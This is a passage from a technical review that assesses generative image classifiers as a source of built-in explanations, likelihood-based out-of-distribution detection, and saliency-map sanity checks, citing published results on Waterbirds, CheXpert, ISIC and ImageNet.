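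Diffusion classifiers sometimes depend less on backgrounds than discriminative classifiers do. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tested models trained from scratch on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the group of images where accuracy was lowest, the diffusion classifier scored 79.4% and a standard discriminative network scored 32.2%. Which type of classifier depends less on backgrounds probably varies a great deal with the training data and the discriminative model used for comparison.

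Fathi and colleagues also found a bias towards large objects. When the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, the diffusion classifier rejected it 95% of the time. When it misnamed a smaller one, the diffusion classifier rejected it 59% of the time and OpenCLIP 77%. They attribute the bias to the score, which adds up errors over area. This seems plausible, but an object named the same way in both captions affects the result only if the captions lead to different estimates there. Small differences spread over a large fork could outweigh a large difference on a small object, and D_j would show whether this happens.

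One remedy is to give the object more weight. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a method, MDC, that multiplies the denoising errors by a soft mask taken from the model's attention. The total weighted error is still an exact sum over locations. But MDC also adds a term that compares the structure of the image and the attention map, and this term need not split by location.

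#### Models that work on compressed codes

Stable Diffusion and many other diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image. An encoder reduces, for example, 256 by 256 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. The score can then be divided exactly among the cells, but not among the pixels. Kong and colleagues enlarge their maps to the size of the image by interpolation, so the smooth outlines in the pictures are finer than the grid used in the calculation. The encoder also mixes information from neighbouring regions, so each cell corresponds only approximately to a location in the image.

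A simpler encoder can remove this second problem. In an appendix, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compresses each patch of 8 by 8 pixels separately with principal component analysis, a linear method, so each cell's code describes only the patch beneath it. On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but on the hardest Waterbirds group it fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Using this encoder to get better-located maps may therefore reduce accuracy a lot on some datasets and not at all on others.

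### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

The strongest claim for built-in explanations from diffusion models comes from medicine. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion classifiers on two tasks. The first was to classify chest X-rays as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or no findings, using 20,404 images from the CheXpert dataset. The second was to classify skin lesions as melanoma or not, using 10,212 images from the ISIC dataset. Both sets of images had equal numbers of each class, and the researchers held out a tenth of each set for testing.

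They trained two diffusion models from scratch, a convolutional U-Net and a transformer called DiT, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both datasets. For comparison, they trained seven discriminative networks.

| Classifier | CheXpert | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Best discriminative network | 91.6% (ResNet-50) | 95.9% (Swin-B) |
| Weakest discriminative network | 85.1% (ViT-B/16) | 93.1% (EfficientNet-B0) |
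| Diffusion, DiT | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Diffusion, U-Net | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion classifiers competitive, which is fair for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ISIC, where the gap to the best network is about 11 test images. On CheXpert, however, the best diffusion model trails ResNet-50 by 5.5 points, or more than 100 images. The diffusion models were at a disadvantage because they trained without the rotations, flips and blurring that the discriminative networks received.

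#### Deciding by vote

Instead of averaging the errors, Favero and colleagues take a vote. They add noise to the image 501 times, at random levels. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the class with the smaller error, and the class with more votes wins. This beat averaging on CheXpert, especially with many copies. (Their printed formula for the posterior lacks a minus sign and would favour the class with the larger error, but their code chooses the smaller one.)

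Voting has a further advantage that they do not mention. Some diffusion models predict the noise and others predict the clean image, and the two errors differ by a factor that depends on the noise level. This factor changes the average error but not the votes, because each vote compares the two classes' errors at the same noise level.

The drawback is that the vote can no longer be split into contributions from individual pixels. Suppose the error under "effusion" minus the error under "healthy" is −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5 for three noisy copies. "Effusion" wins the vote two to one, but the average error is lower under "healthy". A map of averaged errors would then add up to evidence for "healthy", even though it lost the vote.

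This is a pity, because the U-Net and DiT would otherwise suit such maps well. They work on wavelet coefficients, which replace each 2 by 2 block of pixels with four scaled sums and differences. Like the cosine transform in the IB-INN, this transform preserves distances and is easy to reverse, so the averaged error would split exactly over the original pixels.

#### Uncertainty from the votes

The votes also measure uncertainty, since a close result such as 260 to 241 suggests a more doubtful case than 490 to 11. When Favero and colleagues discarded the 45% of images with the most divided votes, Stable Diffusion's accuracy rose to 100% on ISIC and 95% on CheXpert.

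So the votes carry information about likely mistakes. But accuracy should rise in this way for any classifier with a reasonable confidence score, and Favero and colleagues report the test only for the diffusion models. They compare the votes to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, but here one network produces all the votes. If that network has learned a misleading pattern, the votes could agree and still be wrong. An image that fits neither class may also produce a large majority for one of them, because each vote records only which of the two errors is smaller.

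Even with only two classes, classifying one image takes 3.72 seconds on an A100, a fast data-centre processor.

### Counterfactuals made with guidance

Favero and colleagues explain a prediction by adding some noise to the image, denoising it conditioned on the other class, and mapping what changed. On a noise scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), they start at 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for skin lesions, and denoise in 256 steps.

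Simply switching the label may have little visible effect, so they use classifier-free guidance, a common technique in image generation. The network makes one prediction x̂ of the clean image with the class c and another without any class, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · x̂(c) − w · x̂(no class)

The guidance strength used is w = 7.5, which gives the class 8.5 times its normal effect on the prediction. If a pixel's predicted brightness is 0.50 without a class and 0.52 with the class "healthy", the guided prediction is 0.50 + 8.5 × 0.02 = 0.67.

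The published examples look sensible. A melanoma changes colour and intensity when the target is a benign lesion, and the signs of effusion recede in both lungs when the target is a healthy chest. Favero and colleagues call the classifiers "naturally explainable". They write that the difference maps show how the model reaches its decision, because it predicts the class with the smallest reconstruction error.

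The difference maps do not show those errors, however. The same network produces the decision and the counterfactual, but in different ways:

| | Decision | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level | 501 random levels | One starting level, chosen for each dataset |
| Denoising | One prediction per noisy copy | 256 successive steps |
| Guidance | None | Strength 7.5 |
| Result | A vote over errors | A new image |

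Guidance is probably the most serious difference. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* reports that guidance makes generative classifiers less accurate, perhaps because it sharpens part of the distribution to produce attractive images, which distorts the likelihoods. The counterfactual therefore comes from a version of the model that would classify differently and often less accurately.

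The starting noise also affects the counterfactual. It erases details unrelated to disease, such as the texture of a rib, and the model generates replacements. Favero and colleagues also denoise the image under its own class. Comparing this reconstruction with the counterfactual, using the same noise for both, should remove many of the differences caused by the replaced details. Lowering the guidance would show how much of the remaining change came from exaggeration.

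### Good pictures and good decisions can come apart

A mathematical argument in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* shows how loosely generated images and predictions can be connected. Take any generative classifier and mix each class's distribution with one unrelated distribution q:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

The added term is the same for every class, so with equal priors it doesn't change the ranking of the classes or the accuracy. But if λ is 0.01, then 99% of the generated images come from q, so the model could classify X-rays exactly as before while generating almost entirely unrelated images.

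In a milder case from practice, a diffusion classifier being trained on photographs of faces reached 90% accuracy at detecting blond hair while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. Later in training, the same starting noise produced a blond man, a rare group in the data. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had come to rely less on the link between hair colour and gender, and calls generation a built-in interpretability method. It also says that generating a feature is sufficient but not necessary to show that the classifier uses it. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because a feature that appears equally often under every label can't help the classifier choose between labels.

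With a flow, exact inversion and simple arithmetic guarantee that the prediction changes for the edited image, but a partly noised and guided image has no such guarantee. Counterfactuals from a diffusion classifier therefore need testing, at minimum by classifying the edited image to see whether the prediction changes. Favero and colleagues don't report this test. Their evidence is a set of example images, all from the U-Net, which was the least accurate on CheXpert of their fine-tuned and newly trained models. They report no measure of faithfulness and no ratings from radiologists or dermatologists.

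Related medical work has not yet filled this gap. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) examines faithfulness, but for a model that generates MRI scans of a single class, so there is no classification to explain. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) creates "healthy" and "diseased" versions of images using only the classifier, but leaves whether clinicians find them useful to future work.

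### Using diffusion to explain another classifier

More often, researchers use diffusion models to generate counterfactuals for a separate, discriminative classifier. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) first use a heatmap to find the region that matters to the classifier. A diffusion model then redraws only this region, and the classifier's gradients steer the image towards the target class.

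This is post hoc, but it ties the image to the decision more directly than Favero and colleagues' method does, because the classifier being explained influences the image as it develops. The risk is that the other models used to make the image contribute too much to it. An earlier method, DVCE, uses gradients from a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks, and Luu and colleagues warn that people may then credit the original classifier with what the second one has learned. People could make the same mistake with the diffusion model, which can draw realistic fur whether or not the classifier uses fur in its decision.

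*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its diffusion network contains a layer that predicts named concepts such as "smiling", and a user makes a counterfactual by switching a concept on or off. A separate classifier recognized the requested change in 97.9% of the test faces. This shows that the edits are visible, but testing the built-in explanation would also require checking the network's own concept layer.

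When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, which are very rare in the training photographs, only 1.3% of the edits succeeded, compared with 74.8% for a version of DVCE. They count this as an advantage because the images stay realistic. It could be a disadvantage for someone auditing a classifier, because if adding a beard to a woman would change the prediction, a method that doesn't produce such images wouldn't reveal it.

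## Using the likelihood to tell whether a prediction can be trusted

A classifier has to choose one of its classes even when the input belongs to none of them. A generative classifier can give such an input a low likelihood under every class, and the system could then warn the user or refuse to answer. This warning wouldn't explain the prediction, because p(x), the input's overall likelihood under the model, plays no part in choosing the class.

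Li and colleagues proposed two forms of the warning. One rejects an input if −log p(x) is too many standard deviations above its average over the training data. The other applies the same rule to −log p(x, y), where y is the predicted class, with a separate threshold for each class. Both use numbers that the classifier already computes, whereas a separate detector might rely on different features from the classifier.

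### Three ways to set the threshold

The simplest test rejects every image whose log-likelihood is below a threshold. If 10% of the training images fall below it, the test will wrongly reject about 10% of ordinary images.

This test accepts anything with a high likelihood, which can be a mistake. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 heads would be good evidence that someone had swapped the coin, because almost all sequences from the original coin have roughly 60 heads. Similarly, almost all codes from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell away from its centre.

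In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed checking whether the likelihood is typical. For a single image, the typicality test accepts x if

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) for familiar data and ε sets how strict the test is. It rejects images that are too likely as well as images that are too unlikely.

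Mackowiak and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of ImageNet images are very lopsided, so thresholds at equal distances from the average treat the two sides unequally. In their illustration, 9.8% of the training images fall below the lower threshold and only 0.2% above the upper one. They introduced a two-tailed quantile test, which puts the same share of training images beyond each threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the average log-likelihood is −100 and each test rejects 10% of the training images:

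| Test | Rejects log-likelihoods | Image at −85 | Image at −125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | below −122 | accepted | rejected |
| Typicality | below −122 or above −78 | accepted | rejected |
| Two-tailed quantile | below −130 or above −88 | rejected | accepted |

The quantile test is better than the typicality test at catching suspiciously likely images, but it misses some unlikely ones. In practice, Mackowiak and colleagues saw only minor differences between the two.

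### Corrupted photographs

Mackowiak and colleagues tried to detect ImageNet photographs corrupted in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in percent, that the test ranks a random corrupted image as more unusual than a random clean one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Corruption | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = ∞ |
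|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 95.3 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| Low contrast | 97.0 | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Fog | 96.5 | 96.5 | 36.1 |
| Motion blur | 84.9 | 81.3 | 46.3 |
| JPEG compression | 55.6 | 51.2 | 47.0 |
| Frost | 45.4 | 43.2 | 38.9 |
| Brightness | 43.5 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Snow | 33.0 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Printed average of all 15 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 44.2 |

The printed average for β = 1 appears to be a mistake. The 15 scores in that row average 75.6, while the printed averages for the other models match their rows. With this correction, detection gets steadily worse as β rises, from 77.5 for a flow trained without labels to 44.2 at β = ∞, as expected if the test depends on good densities. Mackowiak and colleagues call the β = 2 model the most robust, but after the correction its advantage over β = 1 is higher accuracy, not better detection.

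The score of 33.0 for snow means that the test ranks a snowy image as more normal than a clean one about two times out of three. Reversing the test would catch snow but miss noise, and a user doesn't know in advance which corruption to expect. Perhaps snowflakes lower the likelihood by adding fine detail, while the whitish haze raises it by reducing contrast. The test uses only the total likelihood, so these opposite effects can cancel out.

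Detecting a corrupted image is also different from detecting a wrong prediction. By the reported figures, the β = 1 model misclassifies 32.7% of clean images, and the likelihood test is designed to accept nearly all of those. The generative classifiers were also worse than ResNet-50 at classifying corrupted images, with a mean corruption error of 98.5 at β = 1 compared with 78.2 for the ResNet (lower is better). However, their posteriors became slightly more uncertain on corrupted images than the ResNet's did.

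All these scores come from the models whose ImageNet accuracy Carmichael and colleagues could not reproduce, so they need some caution too.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

The most serious problem for the likelihood test was found before the IB-INN existed. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained flows on one dataset and measured the likelihood of another. The table gives bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

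| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A flow trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned a much higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap is about 3,300 bits per image, summed over its 3,072 values. A single likelihood threshold would therefore accept a larger share of the house numbers than of the animals and vehicles.

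An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

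Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the two parts of a flow's likelihood. The latent density was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the Jacobian term was much higher and outweighed it. The Jacobian term can't fully explain the result, though, because they also trained a flow whose Jacobian term is the same for every image, and it still gave house numbers a higher likelihood.

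For this simpler flow they could approximate the gap mathematically. If the two datasets have the same average image, the expected difference in log-likelihood is

(1 / 2σ²) · Σ_c α_c² (V_c − V′_c)

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, α_c depends on the network's weights, and V_c and V′_c are the total variances of colour channel c in the training data and in the unfamiliar data. The three channel variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. Because V_c − V′_c is positive for every channel and α_c appears only as a square, house numbers get the higher likelihood whatever the network has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues describe house numbers as sitting "inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean but less spread.

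The approximation is crude, but it implies that making an image greyer should raise its likelihood by reducing its variance. The likelihood did rise when this was tested on both datasets.

The latent distribution in these flows was a single Gaussian, whereas a generative classifier has one for each class. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) found that a mixture of distributions lowers the likelihoods of unfamiliar images for both pairs of datasets in the table. This is encouraging, but on ImageNet the IB-INN's mixture is hardly different from a single Gaussian, because its class means are only a few units apart and its codes lie about 388 units from them.

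### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what flows learn when they are built from affine coupling blocks like the IB-INN's, which use one half of the input to determine how to shift and rescale the other half. The likelihood is higher when the scale factors are large and the latent codes are small. A block can achieve both by accurately predicting the half it rescales, subtracting the prediction, and magnifying the small error that remains.

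Suppose a block predicts a pixel's brightness to within 0.01. It can multiply the error by 100 to get a latent value of about 1, which adds log 100, or 4.6, to the log-likelihood. If the error is 0.1, it can multiply by only 10, which adds 2.3. The easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours, which usually have a similar colour. This works in any smooth image, whatever it shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

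They then tried to block this shortcut by making each layer predict one half of the image from the other, so that most pixels had no visible neighbours. This also failed, because the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to predict the top half almost perfectly. Limiting the capacity of the networks inside the blocks worked better. With a tight limit, the flow trained on clothing gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

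The flows can separate these datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained the flows to lower the likelihood of one dataset, the flows learned to do so. Ordinary training does not favor this separation, because the loss depends only on the densities of the training images. Moving probability between regions that contain no training images does not change the loss, so the architecture determines where that probability goes.

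The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation, that likelihood training is especially sensitive to the directions in which the data vary least. For example, images might have two independent features, one for content with a standard deviation of 1 and one for fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.01. Being off by 3 in content lowers an image's log-likelihood by 4.5, while being off by only 0.05 in texture lowers it by 12.5, even though nobody may be able to see the difference.

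### Densities depend on the units of measurement

Better networks might not fix these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model can fail, because a density is probability per unit of something, and we choose the unit.

Suppose a workshop cuts square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length s has density 1.5√s. Someone who knows this distribution exactly wants to decide which tiles are unusual:

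| Tile | Density by side length | Density by area |
|---|---|---|
| Side 0.1 m, area 0.01 m² | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Side 0.9 m, area 0.81 m² | 1.42 | 0.79 |

The small tile is the unusual one by side length, but the large tile is by area. The change-of-variables formula gives the second column by dividing the first by 2s, the rate at which area grows with side length s. Both columns are correct, and more data would not help to choose between them.

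If the workshop instead records s to the power 1.5, every tile has a density of 1. Neither a single threshold nor the typicality test can then separate any tiles, because every tile has the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, for any distribution in any number of dimensions, some change of coordinates makes the density uniform. Another change can give each point almost any density we choose.

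Probabilities don't have this problem. About 3.2% of the tiles have sides shorter than 0.1 metres, and those same tiles have areas below 0.01 square metres. Ratios of densities don't have it either, because the conversion factor appears in both densities and cancels. Bayes' rule compares "cat" and "dog" using such a ratio, so the comparison is the same in any coordinates.

Pixel values are also a choice of units, because cameras and image formats convert light into numbers in different ways. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with pixels in which about one in 1,000 is white and nearly all the rest are close to black. The white ones look like obvious outliers. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large, so both groups have the same density. A density test would flag only the pixels of one particular dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice. (The paper prints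 the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities match a share of 1/1001.)

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose strange coordinates to defeat a test. Their result means that pixel densities can still detect anomalies, but only when the pixel scale happens to suit the anomalies in question, which has to be tested for each kind of anomaly.

#### A random image that scored high

The problem is worse for densities in latent space. Le Lan and Dinh prove that even when the codes must follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, an invertible map can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing that distribution. A flow's Jacobian term compensates for such a swap, but the distance from a code to the class means does not include that term.

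The distance to a prototype or class mean is not a safe warning sign by itself, and ProtoFlow may be an example. To test its heatmaps, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels, restored the real pixels one at a time, and measured the likelihood of the image's latent code under a prototype. This likelihood was high for the completely random image, which they do not explain. Their score was the latent density without the Jacobian term, so the image's full likelihood could still have been low. The IB-INN test uses the full likelihood and detects noise well at low β.

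### Repairs

Since ratios of densities survive a change of coordinates, an obvious repair is to compare the model with a second one that describes images in general:

score = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Kirichenko and colleagues discuss two ways to correct the likelihood. Ren and colleagues blamed background statistics for the likelihood's failures and divided each image's likelihood by its likelihood under a separate background model. A low ratio means that the background model describes the image better than the trained model does. Serrà and colleagues found that flows assign higher likelihoods to simple images and corrected the likelihood with a measure of each image's complexity.

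An image's complexity can be measured by its file size after ordinary compression. Suppose a compressor uses 4.5 bits per value for a typical CIFAR-10 image and 3.0 for a house number. The flow uses 3.46 and 2.39, which is 1.04 fewer bits per value for the familiar image but only 0.61 fewer for the house number. The house number now correctly looks more suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a compressor implicitly defines a distribution over images, so this correction is also a likelihood ratio.

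The plain likelihood test is also a ratio, whose background distribution makes every possible image equally probable. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs follow that background distribution, in which case they would look like television static. This fits the IB-INN's good results on noise and its poor results on snow, which does not resemble static.

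However, someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies will be like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related proof that no test can do better than chance against a completely unspecified alternative. A background model or compressor is also an addition to the classifier, so a warning based on one is no longer built in.

Flows can also be trained on features that already describe an image's content. Kirichenko and colleagues took such features from an EfficientNet, a discriminative network trained on ImageNet. Detection scores were close to 100% for flows trained on faces or house numbers, but the flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 73% against house numbers. Lower dimensionality can't explain the improvement, because the features still had 1,792 values, compared with 3,072 for the images. But a classifier built this way would depend on a discriminative network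 that the flow doesn't explain.

#### Where the repairs stand

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) proposed a different test, whose success suggests that a model can be well calibrated even when the usual likelihood tests fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) instead concludes that generative models are "not a principled solution". It fits Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and shows that detection keeps improving as their covariance is deliberately made less accurate, so a better density model can be a worse detector. It also reports that a diffusion transformer can fail very badly.

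Papers from 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes likelihoods as unreliable for this purpose and tests the latent noise instead. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is another attempt to fix the problem for flows. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers.

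Density of states estimation checks whether the likelihood, the latent density and the Jacobian term are each typical. This might catch an image whose latent density and Jacobian term are both abnormal but cancel out in the likelihood. Researchers still include it, along with plain likelihood and typicality, when they compare methods for high-risk uses, as in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity.

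### Deliberately altered images

Corruptions such as snow are accidental, but Mackowiak and colleagues also altered 200 test photographs on purpose so that each model would assign them to a randomly chosen wrong class. This succeeded for every photograph on all the models below. The last column gives the detection score when the alterations targeted both the classifier and the detector.

| Model | Average change needed | Confidence in the wrong class | Detection score | Score when the detector is targeted |
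|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 100% | 91.7 | 75.3 |
| β = 2 | 0.014 | 99.99% | 77.3 | 36.8 |
| β = ∞ | 0.007 | 60.9% | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 66.7% | none | none |

The β = 1 model needed about twice as large a change as the ResNet, a real but modest benefit. Its confidence is more worrying. Someone who sees the ResNet's 67% confidence might check the image, but the β = 1 model's posterior would give them no reason to. Mackowiak and colleagues acknowledge that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable in this respect.

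The likelihood is therefore the only warning, and it works fairly well until someone targets it. Targeting the detector lowered the score at β = 1 from about 92 to 75, but required a change about twice as large. At β = 2 the score fell to 37, so the altered images looked more normal than most real photographs. The test is more useful against accidents than against an adversary who knows about it.

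### When "this input fits neither class" is justified

The phrase suggests that the model looked for the features of each class and found none. A photograph's likelihood can't support this, because it depends so little on the class. Even for the most dissimilar ImageNet classes, a typical image's log-likelihood is only about 8 lower under the wrong class than under the right one. By comparison, the log densities of the codes vary between ordinary images with a standard deviation of about 274, even if the codes follow the model's Gaussians perfectly. The Jacobian term adds further variation. An image of an unknown animal could therefore easily have an ordinary likelihood, and a good photograph of a cat could have a low one because of an unusual texture in the background.

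A warning can safely make a narrower claim, such as "the model gives this image a lower density than 99.9% of its training images." Anyone can check this by ranking the likelihoods, and it is a good reason to look at the image again. If tests have shown that the model detects a certain fault, such as sensor noise, the warning can also mention that fault as a possible cause. For the IB-INN at low β, the high scores for noise, fog and low contrast would justify mentioning those faults, if the scores can be reproduced. There is no similar support for mentioning snow or brightness.

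The opposite inference is weaker, because an ordinary likelihood doesn't show that an image belongs to a known class, let alone that the prediction is right. Displaying "input normal" beside a prediction could therefore make people trust the prediction too much.

The claim that an image fits neither class is easiest to defend as a comparison with a stated alternative. If a background model of photographs in general assigns an image a much higher likelihood than either the cat model or the dog model does, the image fits that background better than it fits either class. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and people can dispute the choice of background. However, it is only as good as the three density models, and the background model has to come from outside the classifier.

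## Comparison with attribution methods for discriminative networks

Most people who want to explain an image classifier apply a post-hoc attribution method to a discriminative network. Generative classifiers are less accurate or need far more computation, so their built-in explanations justify using them only if those explanations are better than post-hoc attributions. There is a lot of evidence against post-hoc attribution, but some of it also applies to built-in explanations.

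### How five common methods produce a score

Let S(x) be the network's score for one class on image x, usually the logit. The gradient method assigns each pixel the derivative ∂S/∂x, the rate at which S changes with small changes to that pixel. The gradient describes how S behaves only for images very close to x. If S has levelled off, the gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters.

Integrated Gradients gets round this by choosing a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and averaging the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

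score = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each map by the average gradient of S over that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse grid that has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

In their standard forms, LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs. LIME takes its scores from a linear model of how the output changes across altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and when it leaves out a feature, it substitutes a value from a baseline, usually the training data.

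These methods measure slightly different things, so they can give different but correct results even for a model with a single feature. Suppose the model's score is S(x) = min(x, 1), the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The gradient is 0, because the score is flat at 2. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give 1, the total rise from the baseline. LIME gives 0 if all its altered copies of the input stay above 1, and a positive number if some fall below. Moving the baseline to 3 lowers the Integrated Gradients and SHAP results to 0.

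Some choice of this kind is unavoidable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that scores can't add up to the model's output without a baseline. For example, if a model outputs 0.7 for every image, no pixel has any influence, so every score should be zero, but the scores would have to add up to 0.7. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a heatmap is trustworthy only if they are reported with it. This also applies to the IB-INN's heatmap for a single class, whose appearance depends on how one divides the shared denominator.

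### Maps that survive a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains how a network recognizes birds should change a great deal in both tests.

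They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Randomizing the weights had these effects:

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |

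Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients during backpropagation. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), it had done well on other measures, but its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network or training data. Because objects have edges, an edge map can easily look like a sensible explanation.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how people display the map. The formula multiplies by x − x̄, so with a black baseline, the black background of a digit always scores zero and the digit stands out, regardless of the network. Almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero. But when they took absolute values, as many displays do, the maps stayed similar.

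A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. The failures therefore seem to come from particular methods and ways of drawing maps, not from attribution in general.

However, passing doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map could change with every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels. The IB-INN's pairwise heatmap would almost certainly pass, because it is computed directly from the features and the class means, but a plain gradient also passes.

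### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A more demanding approach changes the image. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records how the class probability falls. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

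*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports good results for Grad-CAM on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the curve of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and inserting them gave 0.888, compared with 0.605. This is decent evidence that Grad-CAM found pixels that mattered to the network. Random order is a weak baseline, though, because deleting scattered pixels probably leaves the hand recognizable for longer. Deleting a compact patch from the middle of each image would be a stricter control.

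According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, the scores also depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. The paper also describes a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. Several attribution methods did little better than random rankings, although later work found that replacing deleted pixels with a fixed value can distort such results.

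Another risk is tuning a method to the metrics used to evaluate it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) introduces a post-hoc method for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and reports strong deletion and insertion results. It adds other measures to show that these results are not just artefacts of the training objective.

Checking whether a map highlights the right object doesn't establish whether the map is faithful to the network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations can show where an object is, but not which evidence a network used. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly on this check. The published examples of the IB-INN's heatmaps have the same limitation.

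### What exact sums do not reveal

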